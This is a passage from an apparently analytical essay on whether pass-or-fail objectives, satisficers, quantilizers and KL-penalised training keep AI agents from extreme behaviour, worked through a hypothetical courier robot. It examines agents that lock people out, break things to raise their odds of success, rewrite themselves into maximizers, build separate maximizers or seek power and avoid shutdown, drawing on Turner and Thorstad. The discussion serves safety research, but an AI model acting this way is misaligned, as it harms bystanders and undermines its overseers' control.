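Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if every controller that satisfies it also meets the designer's intentions. By that definition, the defenders are right that every loophole is a sign of an incomplete formula. But designers can't use the definition to tell when a formula is complete, because their intentions aren't in the formula, which is why Kress-Gazit and Torfah say completeness can't be defined formally.

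Kress-Gazit and Torfah's own example shows how hard it is to fill a gap in a specification. Two programs share a resource, and an arbiter must eventually grant each program's requests without ever granting both at once. An arbiter can satisfy this by alternating grants between the two programs, even when neither has made a request. To discourage this, they suggest strengthening "if there is a request, there is eventually a grant" to "if and only if", which gives G(r ↔ F g) for each program.

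Read literally, this repair is too strong. Suppose a program makes requests at steps 1 and 3 but not at step 2. The arbiter has to grant the second request at step 3 or later, so "eventually a grant" is already true at step 2. The formula fails because there is no request at that step. No arbiter can satisfy it if programs are free to make requests like this. A synthesis tool would at least report this mistake, which it wouldn't do for a formula that was too weak.

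Tools can also help designers find gaps. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe "skeletons", outlines of a controller that mark each output as true, false or open. A skeleton of the flight controller could show that everything after the 101st plane is open, and the designer could then decide what should happen there. But a skeleton could show that the courier is free to break glass only if somebody had thought to put glass in the vocabulary.

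Writing everything down also has drawbacks. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a trade-off between how abstract a specification is and how much detail it gives about the system. Bloem and colleagues say that listing every situation is tedious and error-prone, and that a designer who has to specify the exact behaviour in each one might as well write the program by hand.

### Whether a graded objective would do better

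Critics of Boolean objectives can grant that a graded objective may also leave things out, and still object that a Boolean objective has no default preference for the ordinary way of succeeding. If the courier can walk around the glass door or break through it, the specification F delivered doesn't favour walking around.

A graded objective favours the ordinary way of doing a task only if its score tracks ordinary behaviour. Suppose a courier gets 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per minute. If the careful route takes ten minutes and breaking a glass door saves three, the careful route scores 90 and breaking the door scores 93. A courier with a Boolean task would be indifferent between the two and might spare the door, but this score gives it a reason to break the glass. If the designer charges for energy instead of time, and smashing the glass takes more energy than walking,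 the careful route scores higher. Neither score counts damage to the door, so it is a matter of luck whether the score favours sparing it.

Grading doesn't reliably help the printer either. Bloem and colleagues suggest choosing among controllers that satisfy a formula by penalizing unnecessary grants. If we add this penalty to the original printer formula, the controller that never grants anything incurs no penalty and gets the best possible score. If we instead reward each grant, the controller would gain from provoking requests, much as the cleaning robot gains from making messes.

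The critics are on firmer ground when the score measures the very thing that the designer wants. For systems whose parts should cooperate, Bloem and colleagues propose a different table:

| | Assumptions broken | Assumptions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees broken | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guarantees met | 0.75 | 1 |

Only the order of these numbers matters. The outcome in which everything goes wrong used to count as a full pass and is now the worst of the four. It is now better for the flight controller to keep serving planes after the 101st arrives, and better for the coach to lose honestly than to injure a player and still lose. Quantitative synthesis, which builds controllers that satisfy a formula and also do well on a score, can express such preferences more generally. But Bloem and colleagues warn that defining a good score is never easy, and they doubt that a single number can capture how desirable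 a system is.

The critics' complaint holds against Boolean objectives, but it doesn't show that graded ones are safer in general. A team's owners don't normally need to add "without injuring anyone" to a coach's contract, because most coaches already prefer not to injure their players. A graded objective, such as a bonus for every goal scored, wouldn't give that preference to a coach who lacked it.

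## Whether pressure disappears when success is uncertain

A courier robot scored pass or fail has nothing more to gain once it is certain it has delivered its parcel. While any doubt remains, a robot that maximizes its expected score still has a reason to do more.

### The cauldron and the pink car

In a Disney cartoon, Mickey Mouse plays a sorcerer's apprentice who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. In Arbital's version, the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. This goal looks modest because it concerns a single object, has a deadline and can't be exceeded. After a few buckets the cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's cameras could be faulty, or its memory of pouring the water could be wrong. If it puts the probability of success at 0.999 and another bucket would raise this to 0.9999, the bucket adds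 0.0009 to its expected score, so it keeps pouring.

The argument relies on Cromwell's rule, a principle in statistics that probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 should be assigned only to statements that are logically false or true. An agent that follows the rule is never completely certain that the cauldron is full, so there may always be a policy that takes more effort and has a slightly higher expected score.

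Yudkowsky makes the same point about an AI that has to paint one car pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance. If turning all the matter within reach into pink cars raised the probability a little further, that would be the best plan. Yudkowsky adds that an agent will use up all the energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better one that takes slightly more energy.

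That condition is demanding, because extra effort can lower the chance of success as well as raise it. Too much water might crack the cauldron, and a courier that locks corridors might be switched off before it reaches the recipient. So the argument shows that a 0-1 goal sets no limit on effort, but it does not show that effort will grow without limit.

The extra effort may also go into something other than pouring water. Once the broomstick has poured plenty, the most likely remaining cause of failure may be someone emptying the cauldron before 1 p.m. Keeping people out of the workshop would then raise the chance of success more than pouring another bucket would.

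Some researchers include maximizing in their definition of having a goal. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment as intending a set of states only if its policy gives the highest possible probability of reaching them. By this definition, a courier that leaves the corridor open doesn't intend to deliver the parcel, because locking the corridor would raise the probability of delivery from 0.97 to 0.995. However, the definition lets the designer exclude some policies from the comparison. If the designer excludes those that lock people out, this courier does intend to deliver the parcel.

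### Staying good forever

Tiny differences in probability matter even more for tasks that never end. Littman and colleagues consider the formula G good, which requires the agent to stay in a good state forever. The agent chooses between two actions, each of which has a fixed probability of keeping it in the good state at every step. These are some possible values:

| Chance of staying good at each step | Chance of still being good after 10,000 steps | Chance of satisfying G good |
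|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 0 |

An action that succeeds with probability 0.9999 at each step will usually last for thousands of steps, but it eventually fails if repeated forever, so its satisfaction probability is 0. A maximizer would give up almost anything else to raise the per-step probability from 0.9999 to 1. Yet it is indifferent between 0.9999 and 0.5, so it may pick the 0.5 action, which will probably fail within a couple of steps.

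Testing can't reliably show which case applies. An action with a 0.9999 chance of staying good will complete 10,000 trials without a failure 37% of the time, and will then look the same as a perfect one. Littman and colleagues show that no finite number of trials is always enough to find a nearly optimal policy here, and they call temporal logic formulas "too unforgiving" for learning.

The proposed remedy is a version of temporal logic in which each operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. With a 10% chance of expiry, "always good" means "good for about ten steps on average". The perfect action then satisfies the formula with probability 1, the action that stays good with probability 0.9999 per step does so with probability about 0.999, and the 0.5 action does so with probability below 0.2. A maximizer still prefers the perfect action, but only by about 0.001 over the next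 best. The drawback is that the specification no longer requires the agent to stay good forever.

### When the agent can be certain

Cromwell's rule doesn't apply to every agent. If an agent tracks its task automaton, its modelled probability of success is exactly 1 once the automaton for `F delivered` enters "done", and an agent maximizing that probability then has no reason to continue.

However, the agent is certain about a label rather than about the world. Suppose the labelling function makes "delivered" true when a sensor in the recipient's tray detects a weight. An agent scored on this label will stop when the sensor responds, even if the weight is a coffee mug. An agent scored on whether the recipient really has the parcel could not fully rely on the sensor, so it would again have a reason to keep checking. Scoring the agent on the label therefore makes it stop dependably but also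 lets a mug fool it, and the agent might even put the mug there itself.

Certainty also comes too late to stop a maximizing courier from locking the corridor on its way to the recipient.

Computers can round a high probability up to certainty. Standard double-precision arithmetic stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, so a broomstick whose doubt about success fell tenfold with each bucket would calculate no gain from more buckets after the seventeenth, though the workshop might already be flooded.

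Young raises a more practical objection in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026), saying that there is no empirical evidence so far that an agent would become a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty, and that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". This is a fair reply to anyone who expects every AI system to behave like the broomstick. It has less force against the cauldron argument, which concerns agents that explicitly maximize a probability. A chatbot may finish its answer without having worked out whether more effort would have made success more likely.

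### Charging for effort

A small charge for effort can stop a maximizer well short of certainty. Suppose that an agent checks its work n times, which gives it a success probability of 1 − 0.1ⁿ, and that each check costs 0.001 of the value of success:

| Checks | Success probability | Total cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
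| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.9959 |

A fourth check would raise the success probability by 0.0009 but carry a penalty of 0.001, so the agent stops at three. If the penalty were a tenth as large, the agent would run only one more check.

The effect depends on how quickly the gains from extra checks shrink. If n checks gave a success probability of 1 − 1/n instead, the agent would make 32 checks with a penalty of 0.001 per check, and 1,000 with a penalty of 0.000001.

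*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to planning. It subtracts a penalty for computation from the agent's utility, so the agent stops searching once more planning would gain less than the penalty it adds. The agent is still a maximizer, although the paper presents the penalty as a way to incorporate Simon's satisficing. Because of the penalty, the agent is no longer indifferent among passing runs and prefers those that take less computation.

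The designer has to set the penalty for each action, and a penalty that covers only the robot's own time and energy doesn't protect anyone else. If locking the corridor takes one button press with a penalty of 0.001, the courier will do it to gain 0.025 in success probability. To deter it, the designer would have to set the penalty for locking people out above 0.025, which means valuing their inconvenience in units of delivered parcels. Littman and colleagues give scuffing a wall and dropping a clean fork as household examples of how awkward such penalties are.

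A penalty can even make harm the higher-scoring choice, just as losing one point per minute made it worth breaking the glass door to save time.

These calculations also assume that an agent responds correctly to the downsides of its actions, and a trained agent may not. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned one reward for reaching the goal and an extra reward for relieving three artificial needs, which they did by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. An agent could earn at most 0.75 in extra reward per episode, because that was the total level of need at the start.

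Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero. An agent that pressed it and ignored the task could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn more by reaching the goal, so an ideal agent would press the button once or twice and then finish the task. But only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the task reliably, compared with 71 of 80 without the button.

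A penalty of 0.1 per press fixed the problem in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, agents solved the task in only 3 of 20 runs, although calculations on a simplified grid suggest that an ideal agent would reach the goal with any penalty.

The failed agents' choices stayed close to random, unlike those of the broomstick, an obsessive maximizer. This suggests that the button interfered with learning. Metoyer's rewards weren't pass-or-fail, so the experiment bears only indirectly on Boolean tasks. But it does show that a ceiling on reward may not stop a learning algorithm from abandoning the task, even when the ceiling is low enough to make abandoning it a mistake. A designer also can't safely set the charge by calculating what would be enough for an ideal agent.

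### Accepting "at least 0.95"

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 doesn't need the extra bucket, because by its standard a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success is no better than one with 0.95. But the threshold doesn't rule out the bucket either, or any other excessive effort or later side effects. Arbital points out that the broomstick could meet its threshold by flooding the whole workshop, and could go on to destroy the world after 1 p.m.

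Even definitions of imperfect agents often have this one-sided form. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a "bounded" agent as one whose probability of achieving a goal falls short of the best possible by no more than a set failure rate, so a perfect maximizer also meets the definition.

A threshold also relieves the pressure only if an ordinary plan can reach it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a pattern in foraging studies, where animals that expect to eat less than they need tend to prefer variable food sources, while those that expect to eat enough tend to prefer reliable ones. Suppose a bird needs ten seeds to survive the night. One patch always has eight, and another has twelve or two with equal probability. The second patch has fewer seeds on average, but only it gives the bird a chance of surviving. A courier that can't reach its threshold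 by walking carefully is in a similar position, and may turn to plans it would otherwise have no reason to consider.

Some learning algorithms, such as the one in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), stop exploring as soon as they find an action that exceeds their target. This algorithm values an action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its average result exceeds the target.

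Suppose the courier has taken the careful route on 80% of days and locked the corridor on the other 20%. With a target of 0.95, the careful route gets a value of 0.8 × (0.97 − 0.95) = 0.016, and locking the corridor gets 0.2 × (0.995 − 0.95) = 0.009, so the courier stays with the careful route, although that route succeeds less often. With a target of 0.98, the careful route gets a negative value and the courier switches to locking the corridor.

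The method favours familiar behaviour, which isn't necessarily safe. If the courier had spent 80% of its days locking the corridor, it would keep locking it at either target. Researchers have studied the method mainly as a way to learn quickly.

### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

A threshold might protect people very little if the agent can change its own code. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that having a maximizer in charge gives an expected utility at least as high as having a satisficer, because a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The exception is when other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers.

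Suppose a satisficer could reach its threshold through a complicated strategy. It could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, which would then handle the strategy. This may be easier for an agent that can already improve its own code. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have banned every version of this self-modification.

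The inequality shows that a satisficer *may* rewrite itself, which is weaker than the title's claim that it wants to. One commenter asked why an agent that already expected to reach its threshold wouldn't stay as it was. If staying a satisficer and becoming a maximizer both meet the threshold, the rule permits both, and it favours the easier one only if the designer has added a preference for ease.

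Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which the satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. She is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten.

Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine. Her expected total would then be ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So before the toss, she can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer.

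The same thing can happen with a pass-or-fail task. Suppose a courier requires a success probability of 0.9. The lift is broken on half of all days, and on those days its best possible success probability is 0.8. On the other days it can choose between a route that succeeds with probability 0.9 and one that always succeeds. If it takes the 0.9 route whenever the lift works, its overall success probability is only 0.85.

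Neither agent needs to rewrite itself, though. Sally could commit before the toss to the complete strategy of turning down the nine. Armstrong replied that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. That is true in this game because only one strategy reaches nine. If Sally's target were 8.5, both strategies would qualify and she could accept either prize. Judging whole strategies therefore removes the special reason for rewriting, but it doesn't make an ambitious target easier to reach.

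Yudkowsky describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of deciding but may also approve of others, including maximizing. The switch can be small, because a program that has ranked its options can take the top one as easily as any other acceptable one. A system its designers think of as mild can therefore end up with a maximizing step. An agent could also build a separate maximizer, which might keep working after the task is over.

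### Which agents count as satisficers

A commenter in the same discussion also objected that Armstrong's conclusion depends on how a satisficer is defined, and proposed a utility of 1 when the outcome exceeds the target and 0 when it doesn't. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same function to formalize Simon's idea of a satisfactory result. An agent that maximizes the expected value of this function is already a maximizer, so it has no need to become one, and the cauldron argument applies to it.

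That argument doesn't apply to Armstrong's satisficer, which has a threshold for *expected* utility, but if its utility is the number of paperclips, it will accept some strange gambles. One commenter imagined a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so a satisficer with a target of nine would find the gamble acceptable, even though it would almost certainly end up with nothing.

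One advantage of pass-or-fail tasks over tasks with unbounded scores is that no prize can be large enough to make up for a tiny chance of success. The score is either 0 or 1, so the only way to get an expected score of 0.95 is to succeed with probability 0.95.

Armstrong thought the remaining disagreement was about wording, since one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and the other already is one. The difference still matters to a designer, because only the second kind is certain to lock the corridor.

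### Adding a ceiling

An upper limit on the expected score gives an agent a reason not to become a maximizer. One commenter suggested a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Becoming a paperclip maximizer would push the expected number above 11, giving the agent a utility of 0. Armstrong also proposed a doubly bounded satisficer, with both an upper and a lower limit.

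If the courier had to keep its success probability between 0.95 and 0.98, it would accept the careful route and reject locking the corridor every day, which would raise the probability to 0.995. But it could still stay within the limits by locking the corridor on 97.5% of days and leaving the parcel in a cupboard on the rest, which would give an overall success probability of about 0.97. The ceiling also gives the courier no reason to avoid building a machine that keeps the probability within the limits as accurately as possible.

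SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents that try to meet a target rather than maximize. The project calls these targets aspirations.

Suppose an agent should bring home three apples on average. It takes a bus that reaches the market with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home empty-handed. At the market it can buy one bag of three apples or two bags. Before it boards the bus, its average can be anything from 2 (one bag every time) to 4 (two bags every time), and the target of 3 is halfway. If the agent reaches the market, its average can be anything from 3 to 6, so it again aims for the halfway point, 4.5, and tosses a coin to choose between one bag and two. Its overall average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. A satisficer that required *at least* three could have bought two bags every time.

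*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this method to several quantities at once and to sets of acceptable values. At each step the agent freely chooses one action, then finds other actions that would pull the expected result back towards the target. It picks at random among all these actions, giving the freely chosen one as much probability as it can. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration is achievable, the algorithm guarantees that the agent fulfils it.

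An agent that starts with an "at least" requirement can also acquire upper limits, because the algorithm may shrink the range of acceptable values during the run. According to Dima and colleagues, the agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can never return to an earlier state. A task with a deadline can meet this condition if the state includes the time, though the model then has many more states. The agent must also know the probability of every transition, which is rarely possible outside simple models. The guarantee concerns expected values, so an agent could still reach a moderate average through extreme actions. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest using the remaining freedom to prefer safer actions. The numerical experiments they describe measure how much computation the algorithm needs, not whether its agents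 behave more safely.

Training such agents by trial and error has proved difficult. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), a report on a two-month internship supervised by Heitzig, describes promising results in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The methods did worse in small grid worlds.

In one simple method, the agent aimed for the same fraction of the available range at every step. In one example, aiming for half the range gave only a quarter of the maximum return. Methods that tracked the target from step to step struggled because they needed accurate estimates of future reward. An ordinary maximizer can choose well if it ranks the actions correctly, but an agent aiming at a target has to know how much each action will yield. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents began each episode with the most rewarding actions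 and overshot. Later they learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments suggesting that learning is workable when there is only one quantity to control.

Exact targets also work better for collecting apples than for delivering parcels when success is uncertain. A courier that must succeed with probability exactly 0.95, and whose careful route succeeds with probability 0.97, has to fail on purpose about 2% of the time. A range from 0.95 to 0.98 avoids these deliberate failures, but the designer has to know the two plans' success probabilities well enough to set the upper limit between them, at 0.97 and 0.995. The statistical bound that Adalat and colleagues use leaves a margin of 0.043 after 1,000 test runs, which is wider than the gap between the two plans.

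Dima and colleagues also show how to write aspirations about the probabilities of particular events. The designer could require that the courier make the delivery with probability at least 0.95 and break glass with probability at most 0.01. The courier could then no longer break the door every day, but only if the designer had thought to include broken glass.

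## How the choice among satisfying behaviours is made

A courier robot that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of delivering its parcel still has to carry out just one. Its tie-breaking rule is whatever determines which acceptable plan it carries out.

Armstrong had argued that satisficers might turn themselves into maximizers, but he later decided that this gap was the real problem with them. He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent would also meet its threshold if it sent out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressed the button, or if it forced people on Reddit to think up creative ways of pressing it. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to do the minimum, although people picture it that way. Armstrong concluded that its behaviour is undefined until the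 designer deliberately adds that requirement, which also means choosing what to minimize, such as time or energy.

If nobody specifies how to choose among acceptable plans, the choice depends on how the software is implemented. Suppose the courier's planner sorts its plans alphabetically and runs the first acceptable one. It will choose "break door" over "careful route", but if "break door" were renamed "smash door", it would take the careful route and leave the glass intact. A discount factor would also break the tie, in favour of whichever plan is faster.

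### A random draw from everything that passes

The simplest deliberate rule is to give every acceptable option the same chance. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, build this rule into their definition of a satisficer. Their agent has a finite set of options, works out the expected utility of each, keeps those that reach a threshold t, and picks one of them uniformly at random. The probability that it picks from some group X is therefore:

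(options in X that reach t) ÷ (all options that reach t)

With a threshold of 0.95, all three of the courier's plans qualify, so it chooses each with probability 1/3. On average, it breaks the door or locks the corridor on two days out of three. If no option reaches the threshold, the formula gives 0 for every group, and the rule doesn't pick anything.

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), illustrates the rule with three cards. Box A holds one card and box B holds two. The agent values the cards at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. With a threshold of 3, the cards worth 10 and 5 both qualify, and the agent picks each with probability ½. In two of the six orders, both qualifying cards are in box B, so the agent always takes a card from B. In the other four, each box holds one qualifying card, so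 the agent is equally likely to choose either box.

Both the dissertation and the paper with Tadepalli state that two-thirds of the orders favour box B here. Their own probabilities show two orders out of six favouring B, with the other four tied. Working through other thresholds helps to show where two-thirds does come from:

| Threshold | Cards that qualify | Orders favouring B | Ties | Orders favouring A | Average chance of a card from B |
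|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

At a threshold of 7 the agent effectively maximizes, and at 0 it picks a card at random. Averaged over the six orders, its chance of taking a card from box B is 2/3 at every threshold. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't make the agent less likely, on average, to choose from the larger box.

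Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. If group B contains n copies of group A, each made by swapping some outcomes for others, then for any utility function, at least n times as many permutations make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. Box B contains two copies of box A, and the table's counts for B and A are 4 and 2, 2 and 0, and 6 and 0.

The proof is a counting argument. If the agent favours A under some assignment of values, swapping A's values with those of each of the n copies in turn produces n assignments under which it favours B. No two swaps produce the same assignment, even from different starting assignments, so there are at least n assignments favouring B for each one favouring A.

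A group with more options isn't necessarily preferred if it lacks the copies. Suppose group A offers outcome 1 for certain, while group B offers two lotteries between outcomes 2 and 3, one with odds of 70 to 30 and the other with the odds reversed. If the outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order, a maximizer prefers A in the four of six orders where outcome 1 is worth 10 or 8, because the better lottery is then worth at most 7.

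Under that condition, the theorem applies to any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. This includes maximizers, satisficers and agents that choose the worst option.

### Whether larger sets mean more power

Turner and Tadepalli use Pac-Man to connect the theorem to power. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Survival is like the box with two cards, so most permutations of the agent's values favour it. In their sense, an agent seeks power when it moves to states from which it could do well on average across a wide range of goals. An agent that is dead or switched off has very few options, so avoiding either state counts as seeking power.

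Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple full of traps. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that chooses its final screen by value will leave the room for most permutations. A learning algorithm that never discovers the way out can't show this tendency, and they say that DQN, a well-known algorithm, isn't good enough to leave the room. They speculate that more capable training methods will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

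The game also shows that "uniform choice" can refer to different rules. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder, which is one of five possible moves. An agent that picks its first move at random climbs down with probability 1/5. An agent that picks a final screen at random and acts to reach it will almost always climb down, because it can reach nearly all the final screens only by surviving. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

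Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results like these give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He mainly criticises an earlier theorem about optimal agents by Turner and other colleagues, but much of his argument also applies to satisficers.

Thorstad objects that the theorems count permutations without considering what designers would choose. Permuting the outcomes of `F delivered` gives tasks few people would ask for, such as leaving the parcel in a cupboard or dropping it in a canal. Designers might still find it hard to choose a good objective, but he says this needs a separate argument.

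Thorstad also thinks the conclusion falls well short of implying catastrophe. An agent that likes to keep its options open won't necessarily do everything it can to keep them open. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He also argues that the models are too simple to represent the agents people worry about, because they treat shutdown as one state among many and ignore any reasons a sophisticated agent might have for accepting it.

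In another of his examples, someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Helping would not be the best option under most permutations of these acts' true moral values, but that gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to insult, mug or murder her.

One of his objections replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the earlier theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, Dreamland is an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland much like being switched off, but that would mean no longer predicting behaviour by counting states.

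Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't predict what an agent will do with a particular, well-chosen task. Turner and Tadepalli accept part of this. They say their result is harmless or irrelevant in some cases, including those of aligned agents and agents that designers can't redirect by changing their goals.

However, the example of the old lady depends on the person caring which act they choose. A satisficer that chooses uniformly at random from the satisfying behaviours has no such preference, so the number of harmful ones does matter. We can see this without permutations, because its chance of doing harm is the fraction of satisfying behaviours that are harmful.

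That fraction can be very high. Suppose the courier's route passes ten fragile objects, and the courier chooses uniformly among all the final states of the building in which the recipient has the parcel. If each object can end up either intact or broken, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, only one of which leaves everything intact. On average the courier breaks five objects per delivery. Describing the final states in more detail raises that average, because the pieces of a broken vase can lie in far more arrangements than an intact vase can.

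The figure depends on how someone has divided up the options, and Dreamland relies on the same fact. If the courier's planner lists the careful route at 98 different speeds and each of the other two plans once, a uniform draw will be harmless 98% of the time. If it instead lists 98 ways of breaking the door, the door will break 98% of the time, even though the building and the task are the same.

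Random choice has one advantage when the check for whether a plan passes is unreliable. Suppose 100 plans appear to pass, but three of them pass only because of a faulty sensor. A robot with a fixed order of preference might choose one of those three every day, whereas a robot that chooses at random will pick one of them on about 3% of days.

### A draw from trusted behaviour

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a reference policy rather than a count of the options. The reference policy is a distribution over behaviours that people already trust, such as a record of how human couriers deliver parcels. The quantilizer ranks these behaviours by expected score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes more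 like a maximizer.

Listing a plan at 98 speeds now makes no difference, because the 98 versions share the plan's original probability.

The safety argument is that keeping a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most 1/q. If human couriers do something terrible once in a million runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 100,000. If harm is never negative, expected harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. The designer needs to know only that the reference policy does little harm on average, not which behaviours are harmful.

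Now take a pass-or-fail task on which every behaviour either certainly passes or certainly fails, and let s be the probability that the reference policy passes. Setting q = s keeps all the passing behaviours and nothing else. If h is the harm done on a run, and pass equals 1 on passing runs and 0 on the rest, then under the reference policy:

E[h given a pass] = E[h × pass] ÷ s ≤ E[h] ÷ s

The equality is the definition of an average over passing runs. The inequality holds because leaving out the harm done on failing runs cannot raise the total. If h could be negative, benefits on failing runs might cancel harm on passing ones, and the inequality could fail.

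Suppose human couriers break one door per thousand runs, so the reference harm is 0.001. In 10,000 runs they break ten doors. If 2,000 of those runs pass, at worst all ten doors were broken in passing runs, which gives a rate of 10/2,000 = 0.005. If the task is so hard that only 20 runs pass, the worst case is 10/20 = 0.5. The reference policy is equally careful in both cases, but the guarantee is almost useless in the second.

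The true rate may be much lower than the bound. If breaking a door is independent of passing, the rate among passing runs stays at 0.001 however rare success is. But when success is rare, shortcuts can make up a large share of the passing runs.

The same problem arises if people use the reference policy without a quantilizer. If the policy usually fails, they are likely to rerun it until it succeeds, and the relevant harm is then the harm done on successful runs.

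A designer can accept some failures in return for a stronger guarantee. With s = 0.2 and a reference harm of 0.001, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction kept, q | Probability of success | Upper bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 |

Once q has been lowered to s, every behaviour the quantilizer keeps is a pass. Lowering q further gains nothing, weakens the guarantee, and brings back the original problem of choosing among behaviours with equal scores. If s = 0.2 and q = 0.02, for example, the quantilizer has to discard nine-tenths of the passing behaviours, and a careless rule for doing this might keep the harmful ones.

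When success is uncertain, a quantilizer can still favour extreme plans, but it raises their probability by at most a factor of 1/q. Suppose human couriers take the careful route with probability 0.90, break the door with probability 0.08 and lock the corridor with probability 0.02. Locking the corridor has the best chance of success, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does it with probability 0.04. The probability rises to 0.2 at q = 0.1, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer always locks the corridor. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 that sampled from the same reference policy would keep the couriers' probabilities, because all three plans meet the threshold.

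The bound applies to complete behaviours. If an agent quantilizes every step separately, the 1/q factors multiply. With ten steps and q = 0.2, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) times as likely as under the reference policy.

### A learner that pays for changing

Developers usually train an agent by adjusting a policy until it scores well, rather than by listing possible behaviours and sampling from the list. When they train a language model on mathematics or programming, for example, an automatic checker may give each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Developers may also penalise the model for departing from a reference policy, which is often the model as it was before this round of training.

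A common charge is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If r(y) is the score of output y, the trained policy π then maximizes:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The best policy, π\*, multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. We can rewrite the expression above in terms of π\* as β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if π and π\* are the same, so the maximum is at π\*.

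With a pass-or-fail score, every passing output gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every failing output gets a factor of 1, so the odds among passing outputs don't change. If all three of the courier's plans were certain to succeed, training would leave their probabilities at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for any β.

Training can still raise the pass rate greatly. With β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000, which is enough to raise a reference policy's pass rate from 0.2% to about 98%. As β shrinks towards 0, the trained policy approaches the reference policy restricted to passing outputs, which is what a quantilizer with q = s gives. Training never multiplies an output's probability by more than 1/s, so the quantilizer's bound on harm also applies to the trained policy.

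This is the strongest mathematical result in favour of indifference. The score that deducted a point per minute from the courier gave the careful route 90 and breaking the door 93. If we divide these scores by 100, ignore failures and set β = 0.005, training multiplies the odds of breaking the door, relative to the careful route, by e⁶, or about 400. Odds of more than 11 to 1 in favour of the careful route, which a pass-or-fail score would have left unchanged, become about 36 to 1 against it.

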